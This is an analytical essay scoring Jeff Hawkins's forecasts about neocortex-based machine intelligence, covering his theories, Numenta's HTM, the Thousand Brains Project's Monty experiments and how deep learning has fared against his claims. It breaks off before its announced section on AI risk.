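# Jeff Hawkins's forecasts on machine intelligence and AI risk, 2004 to 2026

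## Jeff Hawkins, the theory of the neocortex, and the claims to be scored

Jeff Hawkins is an engineer and brain theorist who founded Palm, which made the PalmPilot handheld computer, and later Numenta, a brain-research company. Since the early 2000s he has worked mainly on a theory of the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, which he regards as the organ of intelligence. Based on that theory, he has forecast that engineers will build truly intelligent machines by copying the working principles of the neocortex, that AI built in other ways will stay limited, and that intelligent machines will not threaten humanity's existence.

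Hawkins was interested in brains before he worked on handheld computers. He started work at Intel in 1979 and, according to Baker's *Emerging Tech* (2006), failed to persuade its chairman, Gordon Moore, to set up a research group on neurology and AI. In 1986 he entered a PhD program in biophysics at Berkeley. Most of the later dates below come from Baker and the Computer History Museum's *Jeff Hawkins*, and the most recent come from Quach's *The Gates Foundation backs an AI wildcard* (2024) and a January 2025 Numenta press release.

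- 1992: Hawkins founds Palm. He later cofounds Handspring, maker of the Treo smartphone.
- 2002: He founds the Redwood Neuroscience Institute, now part of UC Berkeley, to work on brain theory.
- 2004: He publishes *On Intelligence*, written with the science writer Sandra Blakeslee.
- 2005: He cofounds Numenta to build machines on the book's theory.
- 2021: He publishes *A Thousand Brains*, which presents a newer theory.
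- 2024: Numenta announces the Thousand Brains Project, with $2.7 million from the Gates Foundation, and releases its code in November.
- 2025: The project becomes an independent nonprofit.

Numenta's own release names Viviane Clay as executive director and Hawkins as a research advisor and board member. The museum describes Hawkins as leading the project at Numenta, but the release is the better source.

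### Why copying the cortex looked feasible

Hawkins argues that engineers can copy the brain despite its complexity, because they can ignore most of that complexity. Much of it lies outside the neocortex, in parts that run the body and the emotions. Much of the rest is knowledge the neocortex has learned, which a machine could learn for itself.

The second half of this reply depends on a 1978 proposal by Vernon Mountcastle, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins, that every region of the neocortex does fundamentally the same thing. Hawkins (2017) put it as "cortex is cortex" in an MIT talk, *Have We Missed Half of What the Neocortex Does?* The human neocortex is about 2.5 millimeters thick and makes up roughly 70% of the brain's volume, and its fine wiring looks remarkably similar wherever anatomists examine it. Mountcastle's unit was the cortical column, a small piece of neocortex that spans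 its full thickness. On this view, a region handles sight or sound mainly because of where its input comes from. One learning algorithm, fed different data, may therefore underlie vision, language and mathematics, and whoever finds it will not have to design a separate system for each.

In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins adds other kinds of evidence. The human neocortex expanded within a few million years, which is long enough for evolution to copy a circuit many times but probably too short to produce many new ones. In blind people, the visual cortex takes on other functions. People can also learn to write software, though humans did not evolve to do it.

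This is a respectable argument, though similar wiring is only indirect evidence of a single algorithm. Even if there is only one algorithm to understand, it could still be very hard. In the same MIT talk, Hawkins counted at least twelve layers of excitatory cells in a column, with several pathways in and out, and told the audience to expect a complex function.

*On Intelligence* estimated that building an intelligent machine would take about 8 trillion bytes of memory, or 80 hard drives of the day, and treated the wiring as the harder engineering problem. Bob Colwell, a former chief chip architect at Intel, reviewed the book in *Computer* in January 2005. He liked the theory and wanted Hawkins to be right, but felt that a chapter was missing between the account of the brain and the account of the machines.

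### The memory-prediction framework

Hawkins's 2004 theory is called the memory-prediction framework. According to the theory, the neocortex stores sequences of patterns and uses them to predict what comes next. Howard, in a 2006 review of *On Intelligence*, quotes the definition of intelligence as the brain's capacity "to predict the future by analogy to the past".

Hawkins likes to explain this with a door. In a 2003 lecture covered in the McGill Reporter's *BrainPilot* (2003), he asked the audience to imagine that someone had slightly moved the knob on their front door. They would notice as soon as they reached for it, even if they hadn't been thinking about the knob. They would also notice within seconds if the doorway had become narrower or wider. Since people are surprised only when they expected something else, the brain must be predicting the position of the knob, the width of the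 frame and many other things at once during the two or three seconds it takes to open a door.

Howard lists four properties of cortical memory that make this possible. It stores patterns in sequence, which is why most people struggle to recite the alphabet backwards. It can retrieve a whole memory from a part. It leaves out incidental detail, so we can recognize a face in different light. And it arranges patterns in a hierarchy, as a child learns letters, then words, then phrases. When part of a familiar sequence arrives, the cortex retrieves the rest as a prediction of the next input. If the input doesn't match the prediction, the mismatch draws attention.

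Hawkins and his colleagues later proposed how single neurons might do this. A typical neuron of the main cortical type has between 5,000 and 30,000 excitatory synapses, and fewer than 10% sit close enough to the cell body to make the cell fire. Hawkins thinks most of the others are used for prediction. When about 15 neighboring synapses on a distant branch are active together, they bring the cell closer to firing without setting it off. If the expected input then arrives, the primed cell fires slightly before its neighbors and silences them, so the same input produces different activity in different contexts. Numenta built its first family of algorithms, hierarchical temporal memory, on the 2004 theory.

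### Reference frames, many models and voting

A melody changes even when the listener is still, but most of what reaches the senses changes because the body moves. The eyes jump several times a second, and the hand slides along the door. To predict what a fingertip will feel next, the brain needs to know where the fingertip is on the object and where it is going. The Thousand Brains Theory grew out of that requirement.

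According to Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues (2019), in *A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells*, when a fingertip touches a coffee cup, the column that receives its input tracks the finger's location in a reference frame, a coordinate system attached to the cup. The column stores what the finger feels at each location, such as the rim or the handle. When the finger moves, the column updates the location and uses what it has stored there to predict what the finger will feel. A column that senses only a small patch at a time can therefore learn the whole cup.

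The proposed mechanism comes from grid cells, neurons in a region near the hippocampus that track where an animal is. Each grid cell fires at many regularly spaced places, so a single group of them cannot identify one place. Several groups with different spacings can. If one group distinguishes 20 positions before its pattern repeats, ten groups together distinguish about 20<sup>10</sup>, or roughly ten trillion. Hawkins and his coauthors propose that every cortical column contains cells like these, and with them a second type, "displacement cells", that performs the reverse calculation:

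- grid cells: location 1 + displacement → location 2
- displacement cells: location 2 − location 1 → displacement

The second operation lets a column build new objects out of familiar ones. A logo printed on the cup has its own reference frame, and a single displacement places the whole logo, including its letters, on the cup. The column does not have to relearn the logo or the cup.

"Thousand brains" refers to the number of models. On this theory, hundreds or thousands of columns each learn their own model of the cup, and the brain has no single master model. In a talk summarized in the workshop report *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence* (2021), Hawkins pointed out that a column fed by the eye can register the cup's color while one fed by the skin registers its texture. The columns reach agreement through long-range connections, a process Hawkins calls voting. A curved surface under one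 finger might belong to a cup or a ball, and a handle under another might belong to a cup or a suitcase. Only the cup fits both, so a person can recognize it in a single grasp, whereas with one finger they would have to explore it.

Less of this theory is established than its tidiness suggests. The 2019 paper introduced displacement cells as a prediction, not a finding. Some experiments have found grid-like activity in the neocortex, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the idea, call the function of such activity outside the hippocampal region elusive in *Are Grid-Like Representations a Component of All Perception and Cognition?* (2022). The case for extending the theory to abstract thought is weaker still. Hawkins and colleagues argue that language and mathematics must also use locations because the circuitry is similar throughout the neocortex. That may be so, but the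 argument depends entirely on Mountcastle's claim of uniformity.

### The trouble with "old brain, new brain"

*A Thousand Brains* opens with a chapter titled "Old Brain—New Brain". Hawkins calls the neocortex the new brain and the rest of the brain the old brain. He thinks engineers building intelligent machines can mostly leave the old brain out.

Many neuroscientists dislike this division, partly because it gets the history wrong. Neurobiologists have long rejected the idea that newer brain structures were piled on older ones, as Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020) point out in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*. *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* reviews recent work that traces the neocortex's ancestry to the earliest vertebrates. This hardly matters for the forecasts, because an algorithm's age doesn't determine whether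 it is worth copying.

The objection about function is more serious because it concerns how much of the brain an engineer would have to copy. The cerebellum has expanded alongside the cortex, and the two exchange signals through relays in the brainstem and thalamus, as *Comparative analysis of four nuclei in the human brainstem* describes. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, help to select thoughts as well as movements. Nearly all sensory input reaches the cortex through the thalamus, which may do far more than relay it. *The Thalamus as a Blackboard for Perception and Planning* presents the thalamus as a shared workspace where the cortex's many overlapping models could be reconciled.

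Hawkins has moved some way toward these critics' position. *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay, 2025) acknowledges that the original theory did not explain what the thalamus was for, and proposes a role for it. When a reader tilts their head, the letters arrive at the eye rotated, and the thalamus rotates the signals back, column by column, so that they match what the cortex has learned. In this account, an "old" part of the brain performs an essential step in the algorithm. The paper leaves projections to the striatum, the main entry point to the basal ganglia, outside its scope but calls them "undoubtedly important".

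Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who credits Hawkins with inspiring an interest in brain-like AI, has proposed revising Hawkins's division of the brain. Byrnes would divide it by whether a part learns from scratch, rather than by the part's evolutionary age. The learning part includes the neocortex, the hippocampus, the amygdala, some of the basal ganglia, and portions of the thalamus and cerebellum. It is useless at birth and improves with experience. The hypothalamus and brainstem are outside it and steer it toward food and allies and away from cliffs. Byrnes also argues that the learning algorithm is simple enough to understand, because anything that can learn to parse a scene, put on a shoe and design a rocket engine has to work by general principles.

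The repaired claim is easier to defend and keeps what the forecasts depend on. It also gives engineers more to copy and leaves open what should steer a machine, a question that matters for risk.

### What to score, and how

Three claims need separate scores, since any of them could be true while the others are false:

1. Copying the neocortex will soon yield truly intelligent machines.
2. AI built without the principles of the neocortex will stay limited.
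3. Machine intelligence carries no existential risk, meaning no risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

Hawkins's claim about the brain appears in several versions, and the wording affects how it should be scored. According to the cover of *On Intelligence*, a new understanding of the brain "will lead to" truly intelligent machines. The 2017 talk described studying the brain as the "fastest path" to them. A 2021 *MIT Technology Review* headline, preserved in Choe Lab's *Jeff Hawkins' new book on the brain* (2021), said "we first need to understand how the brain works if we want true AI". The first version would be correct if brain-based research ever produced such machines. The second would be wrong if another method produced them sooner, and so would the third if that method owed nothing to an understanding of the brain. Editors usually write headlines,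 so Hawkins's own wording should take precedence, but the third claim also appears in *On Intelligence*. *Book Review: On Intelligence* counts nine statements in the book's prologue and first chapter that building AI requires understanding the brain.

Dates and conditions need the same care. Howard reports that Hawkins expected intelligent machines to be a hot topic within ten years, which is a deadline for interest and not for a working machine. A forecast about how brain-based machines will behave has no test until somebody builds one. Once the words, the date and the condition are clear, each forecast gets one of five verdicts:

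- Right: it happened by the date and under the condition given.
- Wrong: the date passed without it, or events contradicted it.
- Right result by another route: the outcome arrived, but through a method other than the one Hawkins backed.
- Still open: the date lies ahead, or nobody has yet met the condition.
- Too vague to score: no evidence could distinguish a hit from a miss.

"Another route" is a useful category because forecasters often see a worthwhile goal but back the wrong way of reaching it. *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (Mineault, 2026) checked neuroscience forecasts from 2014 and found that some had been useful in pointing to a valuable capability even where the proposed method failed.

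These claims cannot be scored unless "truly intelligent" has a fixed meaning. In the 2003 lecture Hawkins said that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, was no more impressive than a calculator, because it did not understand what it was doing. He holds that the proof of intelligence is prediction inside the system, and that behavior can mislead. He has a point, since a machine can play superb chess and do nothing else. But if behavior can never count as evidence of intelligence, then no achievement by a conventional AI system could count against the second claim, and a brain-like machine could satisfy the first because of its design alone.

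People therefore need to be able to apply the definition without knowing how the machine works. For scoring, a machine is truly intelligent if it can learn a wide range of subjects, including ones its makers did not prepare it for, and can use what it has learned to predict and to solve new problems about as well as a capable adult. This definition keeps Hawkins's emphasis on learning, prediction and generality. Hawkins never required a humanlike body or human emotions, and neither does this definition. It also doesn't require columns or reference frames, since Hawkins's forecasts that machines will need them are separate predictions about method.

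## Whether copying the cortex has produced intelligent machines on schedule

By December 2026 nobody had built a truly intelligent machine by copying the neocortex. The most developed attempt, a program called Monty, recognizes household objects in a simulator. Whether Hawkins was wrong depends on what he predicted and by when, and he worded his predictions more carefully in some years than in others.

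### The dated forecasts

Hawkins gave dates in *On Intelligence*, at a December 2014 conference covered in 33rd Square's *Jeff Hawkins Makes A Bold AI Claim* (2014), and in a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast.

| Made in | Forecast | Deadline | Condition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Useful prototypes and simulations of the cortex | "Within just a few years" | Enough people work on the problem | Too vague to score |
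| 2004 | Intelligent machines become one of the hottest areas of technology and science | 2014 | None, but phrased as a hope | Right result by another route |
| 2004 | Founders start the "Intels and Microsofts" of an industry built on hierarchical memories | 2014 | None | Wrong |
| 2014 | "We're going to finish this off" | December 2019 | None | Wrong |
| 2019 | Solving intelligence | 2039 | Within five years, Hawkins persuades others, including machine-learning researchers | Still open |

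The "ten to fifty years" sometimes quoted as the 2004 book's forecast came from neuroscientists. Hawkins used to ask them at conferences how long it would take to get a working theory of the cortex, and close to half gave that answer. He commented, "I side with the optimists", but declined to say when the age of intelligent machines would arrive.

Hawkins was right that the field would become popular. By early 2014 Google had bought the AI company DeepMind and hired the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and Facebook had hired another pioneer, Yann LeCun, according to The Register's *Meet the man building an AI that mimics our neocortex* (2014). But the excitement was about deep learning, which trains many-layered artificial neural networks by adjusting their connections to reduce error. Deep networks are hierarchies too, but they were not the basis of the industry Hawkins predicted.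 He meant companies built on cortex-like memory, and he wrote in the book's epilogue that the frameworks behind AI and neural networks "were not the right ones". Numenta was one such company, founded well within the ten years, but it did not become comparable to Intel.

The 2014 remark is the boldest, but it isn't obvious what Hawkins meant by "this". The blog 33rd Square took him to mean, in its own words, computers that think and reason. The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, who spoke at the same event, put the remark under a headline about reverse engineering the cortex (Jurvetson, in *Reverse engineering the neural cortex*). Jurvetson's reading fits better, since Hawkins had just been discussing understanding the principles of the neocortex.

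If the job was to find the framework, Hawkins can argue that he finished early. He told Fridman in 2019 that his team had made its big breakthrough about three years earlier, that "the framework is all there", and that the rest would just take time and effort.

It's a weak defense, because "finish" has to mean more than knowing what remains to be done. In the same interview he said there were still pieces he did not know. Six years later he and his colleagues were still working out what the thalamus contributes, and nobody had turned the framework into a complete algorithm. Hawkins warned against this kind of forecast in the book, where he described a conference speaker who promises a new technology in every home within four years and turns out to be wrong.

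The 2019 estimate is more careful. Hawkins said that if he could spread his ideas and convince people over the next five years, "then we're definitely in an under 20 year timeframe". If not, he didn't know, "but it's not 50 years". By 2024 he had not convinced the field, and a 2025 paper he coauthored describes the leading AI systems as still learning passively from internet-scale data. Because his condition was not met, a lack of intelligent machines in 2039 would not prove him wrong. A lack of them in 2069 would, since the 50-year limit applied even if he failed to convince people.

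### How hierarchical temporal memory works

Numenta's hierarchical temporal memory, or HTM, learns sequences from a continuous stream of data, such as the load on a computer server. Hawkins explained the main steps in a 2016 talk at UC Berkeley:

1. **Encode the input sparsely.** The software turns each reading into a pattern in which about 2% of the cells are active, say 200 out of 10,000.
2. **Learn transitions.** When a cell becomes active, it starts to form connections to cells that were active just before. Each possible connection has a "permanence" score that rises whenever the same pairing recurs. Above a threshold, the connection switches on. More repetition doesn't make it stronger, only harder to forget, so a coincidence in noisy data has little effect.
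3. **Put cells into a predictive state.** Enough active connections prepare a cell to fire ahead of its neighbors, as in Hawkins's account of real neurons.
4. **Flag surprises.** If the input arrives where no cell was prepared, the whole group of neighbors fires. The more groups do this, the more surprising the input.

The third step gives the system its memory for context. Suppose it has learned the sequences ABCD and XBCY. The letter C activates different cells after AB than after XB, so the system predicts D in the first case and Y in the second. A system that used only the current letter could not determine which comes next.

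The sparse code matters because it makes accidental matches very rare. Two random patterns of 200 cells out of 10,000 share about four cells on average. Take a neuron with connections to 15 of the cells in one pattern, which responds only when all 15 are active. The chance that a different, random pattern sets it off is

(200/10,000) × (199/9,999) × … × (186/9,986) ≈ 2 × 10<sup>−26</sup>

or about 2 in 10<sup>26</sup>. The neuron can afford to be much less strict. If any 10 of the 15 are enough, the chance is still only about 2 in 10<sup>14</sup>, so the neuron can recognize its pattern even when a third of the cells it needs are missing.

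The calculation assumes random patterns, however. It shows that HTM will rarely confuse two unrelated inputs, but not that HTM predicts well. Judging that requires looking at its results on real data.

### What HTM achieved

HTM worked, within limits. Hawkins showed the Berkeley audience a system that learned a partly noisy data stream, lost accuracy when the data changed, and recovered without retraining. Numenta could delete up to about 40% of the cells in a trained system with hardly any effect. In 2014 the company released its first commercial application, Grok, which ran on Amazon's cloud service and monitored servers for unusual changes in behavior.

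In 2016 Cui, Ahmad and Hawkins, all at Numenta, tested how well HTM and other sequence learners predicted taxi demand in New York. The others included long short-term memory networks, then a leading deep-learning method for sequences. HTM learned continuously without tuning for the task and was about as accurate as the best of them, which is a respectable result but on a narrow problem.

Numenta also published its own test, the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, which scores programs on how early and reliably they spot anomalies in streams of data. HTM did well on it. In 2021 Wu and Keogh, who study time series, argued that this benchmark and several other popular ones were too flawed to measure progress, because some anomalies were trivially easy to find and some labels were wrong. In the New York taxi data, for instance, they pointed to unusual days that had no label, so a program that correctly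 noticed one would lose points for a false alarm. A high score is therefore poor evidence that HTM was good at finding anomalies, though the flaws don't prove it was bad.

Leading deep-learning researchers liked Hawkins's ideas more than his algorithms. In a May 2014 Reddit Q&A, preserved in Yuret (2014), *Reddit AMA with Yann Lecun*, LeCun said Hawkins had the right intuition and philosophy about HTM, and agreed that future AI would be hierarchical and would predict through time. But he thought Hawkins had greatly underestimated how hard it would be to make these ideas work, and he knew of no serious task on which HTM came close to the state of the art. He also wanted to know whether the algorithm minimized any objective function, meaning a measurable quantity that it provably improved. Hinton similarly told The Register that Hawkins had great insights about the brain but that his algorithms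 were "disappointing".

Hawkins blamed the tests when he spoke to Fridman. He said the standard benchmarks rewarded huge datasets and computing power, which a small lab did not have, and that none measured continuous learning, which HTM was designed for. He had a point, since a field that only rewards improvements of 0.1% on existing tests will be slow to notice a different kind of machine. But this doesn't excuse everything, because HTM had been in development for about a decade by then, and a method that captures how the cortex learns should have been clearly ahead at something other people cared about.

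HTM is now mostly of historical interest. By early 2019 Numenta was adding sparseness, one of HTM's ingredients, to conventional neural networks, which Hawkins called a "baby step". The company now makes large language models cheaper to run, so it makes its money from the kind of AI that Hawkins said would stay limited. The attempt to build a cortex-like machine went with the Thousand Brains Project when it became a separate nonprofit in 2025. Pan (2026), in *on intelligence chapter summary*, judges that the 2004 framework was right about what the brain does and almost certainly wrong about how to engineer a machine that does it, a judgment that seems fair for HTM.

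### How Monty works

Monty, the project's software, is named after Mountcastle and is the first working system built on the Thousand Brains Theory. Its designers wrote the theory's larger idea, learning through movement, as ordinary geometry, without trying to imitate neurons. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) describes Monty's main parts and reports the first measurements of its performance.

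A **sensor module** senses one small patch of an object and outputs the patch's location, which way its surface faces and curves, and details such as color. A **learning module**, the counterpart of a cortical column, stores these outputs as points in a three-dimensional reference frame for each object. It can learn a point from a single exposure because it stores what the sensor detected by location, without changing anything else it has stored.

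To recognize an object, the learning module keeps a long list of hypotheses, each of which combines an object, a rotation of that object and a location on it. "This is the mug, lying on its side, and the sensor is on the rim" would be one. After every movement the module does the following for each hypothesis still in contention:

- It works out where the sensor should now be on the object. If the hypothesis has the object at rotation R and the sensor moved by v, the new location is the old one plus R<sup>−1</sup>v.
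- It compares what the sensor finds with what the module has stored near that location.
- It raises or lowers the score of the hypothesis. A mismatch in the shape of the surface can lower the score, while a mismatch in color cannot, so Monty can recognize a familiar mug in a new color.

Monty stops when one hypothesis is far enough ahead of the others, or when it runs out of steps.

Monty moves its sensor according to simple policies. One makes the sensor trace prominent curves, such as a rim or a handle. Another compares the two leading hypotheses and sends the sensor to the spot where they differ most. For example, if the hypotheses are a mug and a soup can, the sensor moves to where the handle would be.

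Several learning modules can also vote by sending each other their leading hypotheses, adjusted for the distance between their sensors. Two modules therefore support each other's hypotheses only if their patches would fit together on the same object in the same position, not merely if both have detected something mug-like.

### The 2025 experiments

The team tested Monty in a simulator on 77 household objects, presented one at a time. During training, Monty saw each object from 14 angles, corresponding to the faces and corners of a cube, and the researchers told it which object it was looking at and how the object was turned.

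| Test condition | Correct object | Median rotation error |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations from training | 98.6% | 0° |
| Sensor noise added | 95.1% | 3° |
| New rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| Noise and new rotations | 88.1% | 6° |
| Noise, new rotations, and every surface the same blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The last row is the most impressive. Monty identified nearly three quarters of the objects by shape alone, even though many household objects differ mainly in their labels and it had never encountered any of these in that color.

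Movement and voting had more mixed effects. Letting Monty trace curves around an object helped it reach a confident answer more often and in fewer steps. Also having it check where two hypotheses differed helped only slightly, raising accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4% and cutting the median number of steps from 30 to 28. Adding more voting modules made recognition much faster but left accuracy about the same.

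Leadholm and colleagues compared Monty with vision transformers, a standard kind of deep network for images. They trained some from scratch and fine-tuned others that had been pretrained on 14 million pictures. Monty needed far less data than the networks trained from scratch. After a single view of each object, Monty was right about 50% of the time, against about 30% for a transformer trained from scratch and 1.3% for guessing. After eight views it was right 88% of the time, although its average rotation error was still 46 degrees. The pretrained transformer learned to name the objects about as quickly as Monty but was much worse at working out their orientation.

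The biggest difference was in continual learning. The researchers taught both systems the 77 objects one after another, without returning to earlier ones. Monty's accuracy fell only slightly, while the pretrained transformer overwrote what it had learned about earlier objects, a well-known weakness of deep networks called catastrophic forgetting. Monty has an advantage here because it creates a new reference frame for each new object instead of fitting new knowledge into old storage. But it ended up with only about 4 million stored parameters, compared with the transformer's 86 million, so its advantage didn't come from being larger. A harder test for Monty would have let the transformer rehearse old examples, a common remedy for forgetting.

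Monty also used about 528 million times less computation in training than the pretrained transformer. But nearly all of the transformer's computation went into pretraining on 14 million images in more than 21,000 categories, and one round of pretraining can serve many later tasks. Monty's training covered 77 objects. The computation Monty needs to recognize something also currently grows in proportion to the number of objects it knows, which would be a serious problem for a system that knew as many things as a person does.

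The comparison is also narrow because it left out deep networks designed for three-dimensional shapes, which would have been the more natural comparison for Monty. Monty built three-dimensional models from depth information, while the vision transformers had learned from flat color pictures and the researchers had to add a channel for depth. The researchers acknowledge in the paper that they aimed to show what Monty can do, not to prove it better than every alternative.

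### What Monty has yet to show

The 2025 paper did not test learning without labels, objects that move or change, objects composed of other objects, voting between different senses, or actions that alter the world instead of just moving a sensor. Language and abstract reasoning are even further off. The theory holds that the same machinery handles both mathematics and physical objects such as coffee cups, but so far there are results only for physical objects.

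Copying the cortex has not produced intelligent machines on Hawkins's schedule, even by the standard of a dog. He could fairly object to a human standard, since he told Fridman that human-level intelligence is a false goal and that a dog is intelligent too. But to match a dog, a machine would have to cope with moving animals, learn without anyone naming things for it, and act to get what it wants.

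Work on some of these gaps had begun by the end of 2025. *The Legend of Monty* (2025), a talk on the history of the Thousand Brains Project, covers topics including compositional models, object behaviors, ultrasound and a robot hackathon. In a companion talk, *2026 and Beyond* (2025), Hawkins set three goals for the following year: expand the community, build a platform and add capabilities. These goals are too vague to score, since almost any new feature would count as an added capability.

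## Whether AI built without the cortex has stayed limited

Hawkins has argued since 2004 that AI not modeled on the cortex can be useful but will stay limited. As a general claim about what such systems can do, this is wrong. While Monty was learning to recognize household objects, deep-learning systems learned to hold conversations, drive taxis and prove theorems. Hawkins has a stronger case about how these systems learn, and perhaps about how they see.

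### The case against deep learning

Hawkins thinks language models learn from the wrong material. In a 2023 interview with Sima, *AI will not destroy humanity*, he said that chatbots "only know the statistics of text". People learn about the world by moving around in it, touching things and seeing what happens, and their words refer to what they have learned that way, whereas a chatbot gets only the words. He said ChatGPT "will forever be limited in what it can do" unless it could move and interact with the world.

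A person who has handled mugs can work out which way a pen will fall if a mug tips over toward its handle, even if nobody has ever described the situation. A system that has learned only which words tend to follow which should fail as soon as a question departs from what people have written. This version of the argument is worth taking seriously because it can be tested.

Viviane Clay of the Thousand Brains Project gave a more technical reason in *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Jim Rutt Show. Standard training assumes that the examples are independent and all come from the same source, so engineers can shuffle a huge dataset and show it to the network many times. A creature that moves cannot shuffle its experience, because its actions determine what it senses next and what it has just learned changes how it acts.

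Another issue is how much data learning requires. Clay's one-year-old son can copy an action after watching it once. The host, Jim Rutt, proposed testing whether a language model could drive safely with only an ordinary 17-year-old's experience of driving, most of it from the back seat, plus two weeks of practice.

### How the claim has changed

Hawkins has become more polite about deep learning over the years:

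- 2004: *On Intelligence* grants that AI "might lead to useful products", but insists that intelligence has to come from the brain: "No other road will get us there."
- 2014: Hawkins tells The Register that deep learning is "not a brain theory". The article reports that he considers the big web companies' work on computer vision a dead end.
- 2021: Hawkins titles a chapter of *A Thousand Brains* "Why There Is No 'I' in AI".
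- 2023: He tells Sima that recent advances are "impressive", and that he is not against "more limited forms of AI".
- 2024: Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins (2024), in *The Thousand Brains Project*, call their own approach an "alternative, complementary form of AI".
- 2025: He says on The Jim Rutt Show that deep learning is great when there is plenty of data and a known answer to automate, but that truly intelligent machines will work on the brain's principles.

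The word "complementary" is a concession. In *On Intelligence* (2004), Hawkins suggested that a superintelligent cortex-like machine might work out how proteins fold. The 2024 paper groups protein structure with multiplying large numbers, as jobs better left to deep learning or a calculator. Hawkins also compared Deep Blue to a calculator in the 2004 book, and he told Sima that people would come to feel as comfortable with chatbots as with calculators. The pattern is that a task seems to need intelligence until a conventional machine does it.

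But Hawkins has kept his main claim that truly intelligent machines will come from AI modeled on the neocortex, and the goal in the 2024 paper is still a system that can do anything the neocortex can do.

### The uses Hawkins foresaw in 2004

*On Intelligence* lists uses for cortex-like memories, starting with three at which conventional AI had failed: speech recognition, vision and smart cars. Hawkins hedged about these, writing "I am not saying we will definitely build" them. He also imagined, further in the future, machines with unusual senses that would predict the weather, understand proteins or think in many-dimensional mathematical spaces. All six uses now exist in some form.

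| Use | What arrived | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | In 2016 a Microsoft system matched professional transcribers on a standard test of phone conversations | Deep learning |
| Vision | Deep networks took the lead in image recognition in 2012, and by 2023 chatbots could describe ordinary photographs | Deep learning |
| Smart cars | Waymo opened a taxi service without drivers to the public in Phoenix in 2020 | Deep learning, with laser sensors, radar and detailed maps |
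| Protein folding | In 2020 AlphaFold 2 predicted most structures in a blind test about as accurately as laboratory methods | Deep learning |
| Weather | In 2023 GraphCast beat the leading physics-based global forecast on most measures | Deep learning |
| Mathematics | In 2026 AI systems proved a major conjecture about the limits of computation | Deep learning |

The verdict on all six is "right result by another route". Hawkins also got some of the engineering right. He wanted smart cars to combine cameras with radar and learn from real traffic. He also suggested that manufacturers might freeze what the cars had learned so that every new car would behave the same way. But his standard was a car that could handle all types of roads and traffic, and Waymo operates only in areas it has chosen.

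Waymo had been carrying the public in driverless cars for more than four years when Clay agreed with Rutt in 2025 that deep networks were not the solution for driving. Her claim holds only if the task is to learn to drive as quickly as a teenager does.

Hawkins imagined forecasting the weather with sensors every fifty miles or so, feeding a memory that would learn how storms move the way people learn how objects move. He thought the usual method, simulating the atmosphere on a supercomputer, was "dumb and without understanding", like a chess computer. The forecasting model GraphCast learns from past weather, as he hoped, but its training data came from a reconstruction that combines past observations with this kind of simulation.

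Vision is the one case where the cortex contributed to AI's progress. Ahmad (2023), in *Today's cutting-edge artificial intelligence is based on neuroscience*, points out that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the brain's perceptual system strongly influenced convolutional networks, which came to dominate image recognition. This connection to the cortex is much looser than the one Hawkins had in mind, because the networks have no cortical columns that learn whole objects and vote.

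### Proofs and robots

Hawkins told Sima that a chatbot "can only play back text based on what humans have written". Mathematics is a good test of this claim, because a chatbot can't play back a proof that no one has written yet.

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of a conjecture known as VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The conjecture, which had been open since the late 1970s, compares two quantities that anyone can compute from a square table of numbers:

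- determinant: Σ sgn(σ) · a<sub>1σ(1)</sub> · a<sub>2σ(2)</sub> · … · a<sub>nσ(n)</sub>
- permanent: Σ a<sub>1σ(1)</sub> · a<sub>2σ(2)</sub> · … · a<sub>nσ(n)</sub>

Each sum runs over all n! ways (σ) of picking one number from every row and column. The only difference is that the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. Those signs let a computer find the determinant in roughly n<sup>3</sup> steps. The proofs establish that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of n.

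Hawkins could answer that mathematics consists of symbols, which suits a system trained on text. But in his own theory, mathematical thought also depends on reference frames, and an operation such as a transform acts as a movement from one place to another. He admitted to Rutt that he had only parts of that explanation. Engineers got first-rate mathematics from deep networks without copying the cortex, so either the networks acquired something equivalent to reference frames without anybody building it in, or first-rate mathematics does not need them.

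Hawkins does deserve credit for the order of events. He predicted in the book's prologue that machines would surpass people in physics and mathematics long before anyone built the walking, talking robots of fiction. Machines that talk came earlier than he predicted, but walking robots have lagged behind as he expected.

AI built without the cortex is becoming less limited. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes across ten tasks. This doesn't strictly contradict what Hawkins said in 2023, since he was talking about a ChatGPT that could not move, but it does bear on his reasoning. Clay and colleagues contrast their project with a growing approach that trains a system on internet-scale text and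 media first and treats bodily interaction as a sub-problem for later. They think a system should learn from interaction first and build everything else on that. The language-first approach has now made substantial progress in controlling a body, although 39 failures in a simulator leave the argument unsettled.

### What deep networks still do badly

The best recent evidence for Hawkins is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The questions were built from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text.

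Someone who believed in learning by movement would expect trouble in roughly this area. But poor image processing could produce the same errors, so they don't prove that reference frames would fix the problem. A model that answers at least 96% of such questions correctly has also evidently learned something about the visible world.

Continual learning is a more persistent weakness. Ahmad, who runs Numenta, complained in 2023 that a model that makes a mistake will keep making it until someone retrains it. Deep networks are also still prone to the catastrophic forgetting seen in the comparison with Monty. Developers can work around these limits by putting a new procedure in a language model's instructions or by having an agent write notes to read later. But the agent has to find the right note every time, whereas a person gets better with practice.

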